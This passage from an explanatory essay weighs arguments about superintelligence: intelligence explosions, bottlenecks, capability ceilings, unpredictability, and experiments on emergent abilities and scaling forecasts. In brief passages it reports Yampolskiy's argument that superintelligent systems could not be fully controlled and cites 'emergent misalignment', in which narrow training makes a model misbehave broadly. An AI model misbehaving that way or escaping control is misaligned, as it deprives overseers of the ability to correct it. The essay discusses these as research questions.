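Chalmers bases the first premise partly on evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on the method they use. Human reproduction makes human-level minds, but parents cannot keep refining the process to get ever cleverer children. Researchers, however, can improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.

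The third premise needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before. Then the 49th generation is over 100 times as intelligent as the starting point, since 1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107. Now suppose returns diminish, so that a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on:

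1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

In this case the machines never exceed the starting level by more than about 21%, however many generations they build. Both sequences begin with the same 10% gain, so someone who had seen AI improve AI only once could not tell which sequence they were in.

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious objection to this part of his argument, but he still leans towards proportionality. He says the gap in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was small on any broad scale of minds, yet Turing helped invent the computer. This single example is weak support, especially as Turing built on other mathematicians' work. Chalmers also notes that a machine could become a brilliant programmer without getting much better at science or diplomacy. So even an explosion in one ability would amount to superintelligence only if many other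 abilities rose with it.

Chollet's objection is about bottlenecks. In the interview clip AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that systems can improve themselves and says that the process is typically not explosive, because improving one part turns another part into the bottleneck. The arithmetic is simple. Let s be the share of research time that goes on waiting for experiments, and suppose machines do all the thinking a thousand times faster than people. Then

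overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/1000)

MIRI considers AI researchers that think a thousand times faster and guesses that research would speed up about 50 times. This assumes that waiting is a very small part of the job, since research would go about 48 times faster if waiting takes 2% of the time, but only about five times faster if it takes 20%. MIRI adds that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks, which is one reason the world economy has kept growing exponentially. Chollet's best counterexample is science, which has also built on its own results but in his view has progressed only linearly. MIRI broadly agrees about recent decades but blames human bureaucracy, and it offers little evidence that machine researchers would do better.

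Bottlenecks slow improvement without setting a maximum. *Against the singularity hypothesis* divides the singularity claim into three parts: a quantity such as intelligence, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. Chollet argues mostly against the acceleration. Someone could accept his whole argument and still expect AI to become far more capable than humans through decades of steady work.

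### Tasks on which people may already be near the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI capability has a ceiling near human level on at least some important tasks. They think AI could outperform humans by as much as it does in chess on only a few real-world tasks. On many others, such as forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests, they think the outcome depends heavily on chance and the best people already do nearly as well as possible.

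Forecasters often measure error by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it does not). Suppose that, given everything anyone could know, an election has a 70% chance of going to the incumbent. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an expected error of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

A good human forecaster who gives a probability of 65% has an expected error of 0.2125. No machine, however intelligent, can reduce that error by more than 0.0025, because the rest comes from chance.

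This argument is sound for any task that really is like the example. But it depends on the human forecast already reflecting "everything anyone could know". A machine that had read every local newspaper and poll might correctly estimate the chance at 90%, and then the human's 65% would be much further from the best possible forecast. Whether people are near the limit on a given task therefore has to be measured, and *AI is not normal technology* already describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as false or soon to be. The objection also has to hold for a great many tasks before it counts against superintelligence, and mathematics, programming and engineering seem to leave plenty of room to improve on the best humans.

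Narayanan and Kapoor also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They would compare AI with people who have AI to help them, and the machine has no obvious lead over people who can use its abilities. This is a reasonable way to think about who holds power, but the idea of a machine outperforming unaided humans is still coherent. And if the people only slowed the machine down, it would be odd to call the result human ability.

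### From "nobody can predict it" to "nobody can rule it out"

None of the arguments so far depends on emergence or opacity. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry whose behaviour would be only "partly explicable", but his argument for an intelligence explosion would be just as strong if engineers understood every circuit. This leaves open what the inability to predict or explain AI adds by itself.

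According to Position A, nobody can rule out AI far more capable than humans, because nobody can predict or explain what later models will be able to do. For all anyone knows, abilities could stop at many different levels, including some far above human ability. This is a good argument for a modest conclusion, provided nobody has some other reason to expect a ceiling. But abilities could also stop at or below human level, and people who cannot explain the models would not foresee a plateau either. Claiming that AI will far surpass humans, or even that it probably will, therefore requires evidence beyond our inability to predict or explain the models. Similarly, a doctor who can't explain a patient's symptoms can't rule out a rare tropical disease, but she would be wrong to tell him that he has one, or even that he probably does.

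Sceptics sometimes make the opposite mistake, reasoning that because nobody fully understands intelligence or consciousness, nobody need worry about AI. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) rightly criticises this argument, since a gap in knowledge gives no reassurance. The paper also states that current systems do not seem to have hit limits yet. Unlike ignorance, that is evidence about a trend and can support an expectation.

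One can also worry about unpredictability without being convinced about superintelligence. The blog post *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) agrees with the "alarmists" about deploying technology whose behaviour nobody can completely predict, but finds the focus on intelligence less appealing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that powerful technologies have emergent social effects that are hard to foresee. They observe that AI companions surprised most people, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI did not happen. They also say they "do not know" what the period after the one they try to describe will be like.

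A numerical example makes the effect of ignorance clearer. Suppose that the capability of the best AI in some future year can be put on a single scale, and that a person's beliefs about it follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The mean is the person's best guess and the standard deviation measures how unsure they are. If T is the threshold for superintelligence, then

P(capability > T) = 1 − Φ((T − mean) ÷ standard deviation)

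where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A sceptic's best guess is two units below the threshold, and a believer's is one unit above it. Now both of them become less sure, without changing their best guesses:

| Standard deviation | Sceptic (threshold two units above the mean) | Believer (threshold one unit below the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 69.1% |
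| 10 | 42.1% | 54.0% |

Confident sceptics who admit ignorance raise their estimate of the chance that AI will become far more capable than humans, while confident believers lower theirs. The change is large for sceptics, and someone who had been ignoring a 2.3% chance might well take precautions against a 15.9% chance. Position A therefore has real and equal force against people who are sure that AI will stay limited and people who are sure that it won't.

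But however unsure the sceptic becomes, her probability never rises above 50%, and the believer's never falls below it, as long as the distribution is symmetrical and its centre stays fixed. To get from "possible" to "likely", a person has to change their best guess. Past surprises could justify that if AI had mostly turned out more capable than forecasters expected, because the forecasts would then be too low on average. If AI had exceeded expectations about as often as it fell short, the surprises would only justify a wider curve. A list of unforeseen abilities cannot show which happened, because it leaves out the abilities that people expected but that never appeared.

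The bell curve is a simplification. Beliefs about AI may well be lopsided, with a long tail of extreme outcomes, in which case greater uncertainty can move the average as well as the spread. Anyone who argues this way still has to explain why the tail is longer at the top than at the bottom. Good's intelligence explosion might be a reason, but opacity is not, because it hides obstacles as well as abilities.

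### Predicting an agent smarter than oneself

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues for a stronger kind of unpredictability. He claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence.
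2. Then that person could make the same decisions.
3. So that person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

This argument is strongest when a person has to predict the system using only her own mind. If she could run an exact copy of the system on the same inputs, she could see its next decision without becoming any smarter. The conclusion is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Yampolskiy says explicitly that predictions can still be better than random, and he rules out only predicting every action correctly.

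Yampolskiy's own example of chess shows that an observer can predict an outcome without predicting the moves that lead to it. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, did not know which moves it would make. Suppose a club player can guess its next move 40% of the time. Her chance of guessing all its moves in a 40-move game is 0.4⁴⁰, or about one in ten thousand trillion, yet she can be nearly certain that it will beat her. Yampolskiy quotes a description of this state of mind as "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. As an agent gets more intelligent, observers become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome.

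The prediction about chess is easy because everyone knows Deep Blue's goal and how well it plays. If a system's goals were unknown, observers could make neither kind of prediction. In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom suggests that people could still predict much, in broad terms, about a world run by superintelligences if they knew what values the makers had given them. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) uses unpredictability as part of its argument that nobody could fully control such systems.

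Neither the proof nor the chess reply settles whether machine capability has a ceiling, because both start from the assumption that the machine is smarter than people and concern only what people could know about it. Nor can anyone infer from a system's unpredictability that it is smart, since dice are unpredictable too. Yampolskiy himself quotes the point that an AI less competent than a human overall could surprise people if it searched among options that humans find hard to handle. A developer whose model does something baffling has learned that her understanding of the model was wrong, but she still has to test whether the model is any good.

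### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, named a more general obstacle to prediction "computational irreducibility". A process is irreducible if the only way to learn what it will do after a million steps is to carry out those steps or do an equivalent amount of work. Compound interest is reducible because nobody has to calculate the balance for each year to find the final one. Money that grows 5% a year for 100 years grows by a factor of 1.05¹⁰⁰.

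Wolfram's best-known candidate for irreducibility is a program called Rule 30. It starts with a row of cells that are all 0 except for a single 1. To get each new row, it looks at every cell and the cells on either side. The new cell is 1 if exactly one of two things is true: the left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the other two cells is 1. The first four rows (leaving out the zeros at the edges) are

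1
111
11001
1101111

The pattern soon looks random, and nobody has found a general shortcut to the value of the middle cell in a distant row.

People who stress the dangers of AI cite irreducibility because it suggests that developers may have to run a system to find out what it does. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given interesting behaviour. The theorem still allows methods that work for particular programs, and Yampolskiy points out elsewhere that a program that plays noughts and crosses is trivial to verify.

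Optimists can appeal to irreducibility too, because a simple story about AI causing extinction is a shortcut through a very complicated process. They can also argue that if parts of the world are irreducible, a superintelligence can't take shortcuts either. It would have to run experiments and wait for results as human scientists do, which would limit how much it could achieve in a given time. But humans face the same limit, so a machine could still be far ahead of them.

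Rule 30 also shows that being hard to predict doesn't make a program capable. It only fills in rows of cells, yet it is about as hard to predict as a program can be.

A system whose details are irreducible can sometimes still be predicted on a larger scale. Yampolskiy cites work by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who grouped the cells of some irreducible systems into blocks and found simpler rules that correctly predicted the blocks' large-scale behaviour. Similarly, nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, but people can calculate its pressure from measurements such as its temperature. The loss of a language model may be a large-scale quantity of this kind, because developers can forecast it without knowing what the model will write. No theorem settles whether particular abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers or finding a bug, are as predictable as the loss, so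 researchers have had to find out by training models of different sizes.

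## Experiments on whether abilities appear abruptly with scale

To find out whether an ability appears abruptly, researchers train models of several sizes, give them all the same test and plot the scores against scale. If small models do no better than guessing but scores rise sharply beyond a certain size, the ability may be emergent. Most of the argument over such plots took place between 2022 and 2024 and concerned models, such as GPT-3, that developers have since replaced. Later experiments mostly use much smaller networks, because training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much.

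### Smooth loss and sudden scores

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, pointed out that developers could forecast a model's loss closely from its size, data and training computation, but could not predict which tasks it would be able to do. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days.

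A hypothetical example shows how a model can gain an ability suddenly while its average loss falls smoothly. Suppose that sums make up one in every 100,000 tokens of the training text, and that a model goes from being unable to do them to doing them perfectly, so that its loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0. Its average loss would fall by only 0.00003, too little for a developer watching only that figure to notice.

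One of their examples was GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition, described earlier. Another was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects, where guessing gives 25%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with under 6 billion parameters all scored below 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Their third example was a set of program-writing models from Google. The share of these models' programs that worked barely rose over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from 6% to 13% when the models doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters. But a rise looks more abrupt on a plot that includes few large models. Ganguli and colleagues give no addition score between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the rise from 8% to 80% may have been gradual.

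They also described how a language model's abilities can surprise people even if they didn't appear abruptly. People can type anything into a model, so it may have an ability for months before anyone thinks to ask for it. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players soon found they could get it to discuss any subject.

A few months later, Wei and colleagues collected cases of abrupt improvement from published results and called them emergent abilities. Their main examples were eight tasks tested on five families of models. Each model saw a few worked examples before answering a new question, a method called few-shot prompting. One task combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's accuracy on it stayed close to zero until the model reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations in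 training, then rose sharply. LaMDA, a Google model, needed about 10²³ operations, five times as many.

That difference means that an ability does not have one fixed threshold of scale. Wei and colleagues also say this, and expect better training data to lower the threshold. They report a similar pattern in training models to follow instructions. In one study, this training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. Another team soon got the benefit from smaller models with a different architecture, so the scale needed depended partly on the method.

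Wei and colleagues also found dozens of tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests written by many contributors, on which even the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM did no better than chance. They called these tasks prime candidates for future emergence. A sceptic in 2022 could equally have said that scale was not enough for them, and the plots alone could not show which view was right.

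### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mostly from the way researchers score the answers. If two people score the same answers from the same models using different methods, one can find a sudden leap and the other a steady improvement.

Their explanation starts from a smooth scaling law. For a model with N parameters, suppose that

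loss per token = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so that loss falls as N grows. As in the example of "Paris" above, the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Working backwards,

chance that one token is right = e^(−loss)

If an answer has K tokens, and the marker gives credit only when all of them are right, then

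chance of credit ≈ (chance that one token is right)^K

LeCun uses the same arithmetic to argue that long answers go wrong. Here is what it does to an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The model gets fewer tokens wrong at every step, but the share of answers it gets entirely right goes from almost zero in the first row to high in the last. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. For instance, a model that forgets to carry a digit may get several digits wrong at once. They used the formula as an approximation and tested whether real models behave roughly as it implies.

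"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. The ability to solve longer problems seemed to appear suddenly with size when whole answers were marked right or wrong, but the same outputs improved smoothly when the measure was how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as expected if a model has about the same chance of getting each token right.

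Small tests caused part of the illusion that abilities appear abruptly. A model that gets one sum in 1,000 right will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), and a researcher may then conclude that it can't add. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more questions, every model they tested did better than chance.

Next they looked at BIG-Bench, where at most five of the 39 preferred scoring methods showed signs of emergence on any task. In a list of emergent abilities that one of Wei's team had compiled by hand, two of the methods accounted for more than 92% of the cases. One gives credit only if the answer matches the target exactly. The other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability, so a model that raises that probability from 24% to 26% can go from no marks to full marks.

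The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two scoring methods. If they produced 80% of the results, they would produce about 80% of the jumps by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this objection, because BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways and the jumps did not appear under the other methods. They also rescored tasks on which LaMDA had seemed to jump, using the Brier score, which measures the error in the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared. By choosing a harsh enough score, they also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of it.

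### What a smoother score does not remove

Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a jump in a test score is poor evidence of a sudden change inside a model. They also show that some of the surprises on Wei's list were avoidable. With a finer score and a larger test, a researcher in 2020 could have seen that small models were getting better at addition.

But people who use a model usually need the whole answer to be right. A phone number with one wrong digit won't reach the right person, and a program with one wrong character may not run. For these users, a rise from 0.1% to 90% in fully correct answers is a change in what the model can do, even if every step towards it was small. The same would be true of a dangerous ability such as writing a cyberattack, which might do no harm until every part is right.

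A smooth curve is also of limited help to a forecaster, because a small error in predicted per-token accuracy can become a large error in the predicted success rate on a long task. Suppose a developer extrapolates from small models and expects the next one to get 97% of tokens right, but it gets 99%. The forecast is off by only two percentage points, but if the task needs 100 correct tokens in a row, the expected success rate was 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰) and the actual rate is 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). Whether developers can forecast the scores of large models in practice has to be judged from their past forecasts rather than from the formula.

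Wei and colleagues had raised the scoring problem a year earlier and thought it only part of the explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss on the right answers was improving while their accuracy stayed near chance, but this didn't let them predict the scale at which accuracy would rise. They also pointed out that some jumps occur on classification tasks, where errors can't build up over a long answer. Schaeffer would reply that multiple-choice marking has its own sharp threshold, which is true, but an experiment is needed to show whether the underlying probabilities were improving all along.

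Schaeffer concluded from the work that bigger models perform better, but that there is no evidence they are more than the sum of their parts, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

The result weakens one kind of evidence for Position A but does not refute the argument. The argument's second step is that people failed to foresee abilities, which is true whatever the reason. But if they failed because their tests were crude, better tests could help next time, at least for abilities that someone has thought of testing. Surprise caused by crude tests is therefore a poor reason to expect superintelligence.

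### Thresholds in loss

The most direct reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same architecture and the same mixture of English and Chinese text for all of them. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions, including school exams, reading comprehension and mathematical word problems, and plotted the scores against loss instead of size.

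Comparing models by loss instead of size removed much of the confusion over scale. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size and however long they had trained. This also explains why the size at which an ability appears differs between models. LLaMA, a later model, beat GPT-3 on MMLU with only 13 billion parameters because its developers had trained it on more and better-filtered text.

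On eight of the 12 sets, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems), scores were no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 11%, since e^(−2.2) ≈ 0.11.

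Du and colleagues show how such a threshold would produce a threshold in size. For a fixed amount of training text, they use the scaling law

loss = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size would remove, and N₀ and α are positive constants. To take invented values, let L∞ be 1.7, N₀ be 1 billion and α be 0.3. A model with 1 billion parameters then has a loss of 2.7, and one with 10 billion has a loss of 2.2. If an ability starts to appear at 2.2, everyone who tests only models below 10 billion parameters will see pure guessing.

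To answer Schaeffer, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability that the model gave to the right option and the Brier score. The turning point was still there. The Brier score did improve a little before it, but Du and colleagues explain why this need not mean that the model was learning the subject. For a question with four options, add up the squared errors in all four probabilities. A model that knows nothing and gives each option 25% gets

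(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

A model that also cannot tell which answer is right, but always puts 70% on option A and 10% on each of the others, does worse. Its average score is 1.02 if the right answers are spread evenly. It can improve to 0.75 just by putting 25% on each option. In the experiment, scores did not fall below 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. A smooth improvement in the Brier score, such as the one Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA, therefore does not by itself show that an ability was growing all along.

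However, Du and colleagues applied the continuous scores only to the two multiple-choice exams. The mathematical word problems still depended on an exact final answer, the kind of marking Schaeffer and colleagues had criticised. The exam results might also reflect models learning the multiple-choice format, which they have to do before they can show any knowledge. A threshold at which models learn the format would look the same on these plots as a threshold at which they learn history or law.

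The figure of 2.2 would also change with a different text collection or a different way of splitting text into tokens, so another developer could not use it as a warning threshold. Du and colleagues add that there is no guarantee of further turning points in larger models.

### Identical models that learn different things

In almost all of these plots, each point represents one trained model. Training involves chance, because the parameters start at random values and the examples usually come in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* what would happen if someone trained the same model repeatedly with different seeds.

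They began with small networks that learned to add. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40, so a network that had merely fitted the training lengths would fail. For each network size, they trained 200 networks (250 for a second task, counting) that were identical except for the random seed. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly.

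A steady rise in the chance that training succeeds can therefore look like a sudden gain in ability. Suppose that a successful network scores 95% and a failed one scores 5%, and that the chance of success over five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score over many seeds then rises evenly, from 14% to 32%, 50%, 68% and 86%. A laboratory that trains one network of each size will see only scores of 5% and 95%, and will probably report a leap at a size that depends on its seeds. Zhao and colleagues found real examples in which some seeds gave a smooth curve and others a sharp jump on the same task.

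The results still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, the model's loss on the worst token in each answer, which can't jump just because an answer crosses a pass mark. So for this task, the difference between models that could do it and models that couldn't was real. One change with size was also abrupt. No network below a certain width or depth succeeded, but some just above it did very well. This minimum was well below the size at which most networks succeeded, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated it.

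Chance can even make scale look harmful. On the counting task, the average score fell at first as the networks got wider, then recovered. It fell because a smaller share of the wider networks succeeded, even though those that did succeed scored higher as width increased.

A grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues makes it clearer what separates the two groups. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that isn't barking is asleep," the correct rule moves the main verb to the front and gives "Is the dog that isn't barking asleep?" A simpler rule moves the first verb and gives "Isn't the dog that barking is asleep?" The training questions fitted both rules, so the models could learn either one. In one set of 80 runs with six-layer networks, most learned the correct rule and scored 100% on new sentences for which the rules gave different questions,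 but some learned the simpler rule and scored 0%. With three layers, most runs learned neither rule consistently and scored around 70%.

The evidence from larger models is more limited. Zhao and colleagues started with existing open models, the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, rather than training from scratch. They reset the last layers to random values and trained the models further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU's training set. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, 80 runs of the smaller model split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other 25% or more. Since guessing gives 25%, the near-zero group must have failed to produce valid answers, so the difference was largely whether the model had learned the answer format. The larger model learned the format reliably from the same mixture.

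These results complicate Du's account. In the Qwen experiment, the MMLU scores split into groups, but the general training loss did not. A developer could therefore have two models with almost the same loss and find that only one of them can do a given task. No one knows how often this happens in the largest models, because developers don't train dozens of copies of them. It may become rarer, since in most of the small experiments the successful group came to include most of the models as size increased.

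### Whether any of this is emergence

Krakauer and colleagues would not accept a jump in scores as emergence even if it persisted across all scoring methods and random seeds, because they also require a new and simpler description of what the system is doing. They compare a sudden improvement in a model to a program that fails until someone writes its final loop. The program then works, but nobody would say that its function had emerged.

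They also distinguish two routes to complex behaviour. In physics, simple and nearly identical parts, such as water molecules, produce structure that nobody put into them. They call this "knowledge-out". A language model is a case of "knowledge-in", because training adjusts each of its parameters to fit a vast amount of human writing. If that writing already contains most of what the model needs for a task, its success may result from ordinary learning. How surprising an ability is therefore depends on how much of the world people have described in writing, which nobody has measured.

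The usual comparison with phase transitions, such as water turning to ice, has a related problem. A physicist can change the temperature and hold everything else constant, but "scale" covers the number of parameters, the amount of text and what that text contains. A researcher who increases scale therefore doesn't know which change mattered.

Krakauer and colleagues sort the claims about language models into three kinds: sharp improvements with scale, abilities the model wasn't trained for, and internal models of the world. They call all three provocative and incomplete. The first two assume that an ability is new, general and absent from simpler models, and in their view nobody has conclusively verified this. They take the third most seriously. Their main example is a small network that formed an internal representation of the board in the game Othello after training only on lists of legal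 moves, without any increase in scale. They are still cautious about this example, because another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network used it to choose moves was weak.

Their standard is demanding, but it is the right one for claims about what happens inside a model. It does less to settle the dispute about superintelligence, which is about performance, whatever people call the process behind it. The name also matters little in newer cases such as "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave much more widely.

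*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, offers a more practical test. It treats a claim of emergence as stronger if the claim holds up when researchers change the scoring method, change the prompt, look at easy and hard questions separately, and examine the mechanism. Separating the questions matters because an overall score can hide gradual progress on the easy ones. GPT-3's arithmetic is a weak case by this test because the jump disappeared when the scoring method changed. The MMLU threshold is a stronger case because it remained after such a change, although none of these experiments showed that the models' knowledge, rather than their ability to use the answer format, had appeared abruptly. Zhao's grammar experiment is stronger still, but it involves tiny models and one rule of English.

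### Forecasting when an ability will arrive

If abilities develop gradually inside a network before they appear in its answers, researchers might be able to predict them. In a small network that learned modular addition, they could measure progress inside the network before its test scores improved. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to use this idea to make forecasts with dates and error margins.

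The study concerns induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in a text. If a letter has mentioned "Mrs Patel" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, a model with this ability predicts "Patel". Researchers already knew which parts of the network are involved. One component, the previous-token head, records which token came before each token. Another uses this information to find the token that followed "Mrs" last time. The first component has to form before the second can work, so its appearance should give advance warning of the ability.

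Howe trained 30 two-layer networks, identical except for their seeds, on an artificial language. They acquired induction between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. In a typical run, the first component reached a set strength about 975 steps before the network acquired induction. The networks reached that strength in almost the same order as they acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match). Loss predicted the order equally well, but only about 50 steps ahead, when the ability was already appearing.

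Howe then held the forecasting rule fixed and tested it on new networks. With a wider network and less repetition in the text, the ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten runs. With a new artificial language, it did so in nine of ten.

The rule broke when Howe changed the training settings more drastically. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step, more than doubled the delay between the warning and the ability. A proportional rule worked better:

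step at which the ability appears ≈ 1.19 × step at which the warning appears

After a warning at step 6,000, the ability would therefore be expected to appear at around step 7,140. In another test with a different learning rate, all five forecasts were right, though with a wider margin of error.

False alarms matter as much as misses to anyone using such a system, so Howe also trained networks that could not acquire induction. In the first language, the rule gave no false alarms. Howe then designed a language in which tracking the previous token was useful in itself, and the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction was blocked. A stricter rule, which also required an early sign of the ability in the model's behaviour, gave no false alarms.

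This is good evidence that an ability can appear suddenly and still be predictable, at least for one simple ability, but it is far from forecasting what the next large model will do. Howe worked alone with a single graphics card and recorded the predictions in advance in a personal code repository, not an outside registry. In public models with up to about a billion parameters, the first component also appeared before induction, but developers had released too few comparable runs to test the forecasts properly. The forecasts also concern when an ability will appear during one training run, whereas Wei and Schaeffer were arguing about what happens between one model size and the next.

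The need for a known precursor is a bigger obstacle. Howe says most worrying abilities have no known precursor inside the network. In separate experiments, Howe tried a more general warning signal that did not need labelled examples. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed a planned confirmation test. It raised false alarms and had largely been detecting changes Howe had made to the training.

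*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports a similar success. It fitted a rule to five models from Pythia, a public family of language models, and predicted when an ability would appear in six others. All six predictions were within 25% of the true time, and the median error was 5%. Predictions based on randomly chosen components were far less accurate than those based on the known precursor. But the test was easy because the models were closely related. Five of the six new models were variants trained on a version of the data without duplicates, and Howe found that induction appears at the same point in all five of the Pythia models in that study.

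Neither study contradicts Zhao's finding that chance matters. All of Howe's unblocked networks eventually learned induction, so a forecaster only had to predict when. But some of Zhao's networks still could not handle longer sums when training ended, and a forecaster would have had to predict which ones would fail.

Researchers have not settled whether abilities appear suddenly with scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a text from October, still introduces emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly past a threshold, then describes the suddenness as contested. The *International AI Safety Report* also leaves open how fast AI will progress. Experiments on small networks can't settle that question, because they track one known ability at a time and don't show how many others larger models will acquire.

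## How forecasts of AI capability have fared

Developers have forecast their models' loss very accurately, but the models' scores on particular tests much less reliably. In 2022, forecasters mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress on tests. Position A casts doubt on people's ability to predict what models will do. This record supports that doubt much more for some kinds of forecast than for others.

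### Forecasting GPT-4

The best-known successful forecast appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same method as GPT-4, none with more than a ten-thousandth of its computation, and fitted the formula

loss = a·C^b + c

where C is the computation used in training, b is negative, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computation would remove. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this formula to predict the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code, and the prediction was very close.

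OpenAI also forecast an ability, writing short programs. HumanEval is a set of Python programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. For a suitable group of problems, OpenAI found that

average of −ln(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

As an invented example, suppose GPT-4's computation is 1, α is 0.5 and k is 0.2. A model with a thousandth of the computation would then have an average of about 2.0, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 14%. GPT-4 would have an average of 0.5, or 61%. Someone who knew only the small models' results could have calculated GPT-4's 61% in advance.

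The method works only for "suitable" problems, meaning those that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts, because nobody can measure a very low pass rate. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its predictions were good for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. If small models never solve a problem, the formula has no data to extrapolate from, which is the case for most of the abilities that people call emergent.

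OpenAI wrote that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". For example, earlier models had got worse at one test as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The published forecasts didn't cover the professional exams that made GPT-4 famous. GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-4 scored around the top tenth. Outsiders can't fully check the forecasts, because OpenAI kept the model's size and training computation secret, and a company has little reason to publish predictions that failed.

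### From loss to test scores

Schaeffer argued in 2023 that many sudden jumps in capability came from harsh scoring. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced what happens to a prediction between a model's loss and its final score on a multiple-choice test.

On a multiple-choice question, a model first assigns the right answer a probability among everything it could write. The probabilities of the listed options are then rescaled to add up to 100%, and the model gets a mark if the right option has the highest probability. On a set of school science questions called ARC Challenge (unrelated to Chollet's puzzles), the original probability of the right answer rose with training computation, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, only 40% of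 the questions had a correlation that high, and marking the answers right or wrong reduced the share further.

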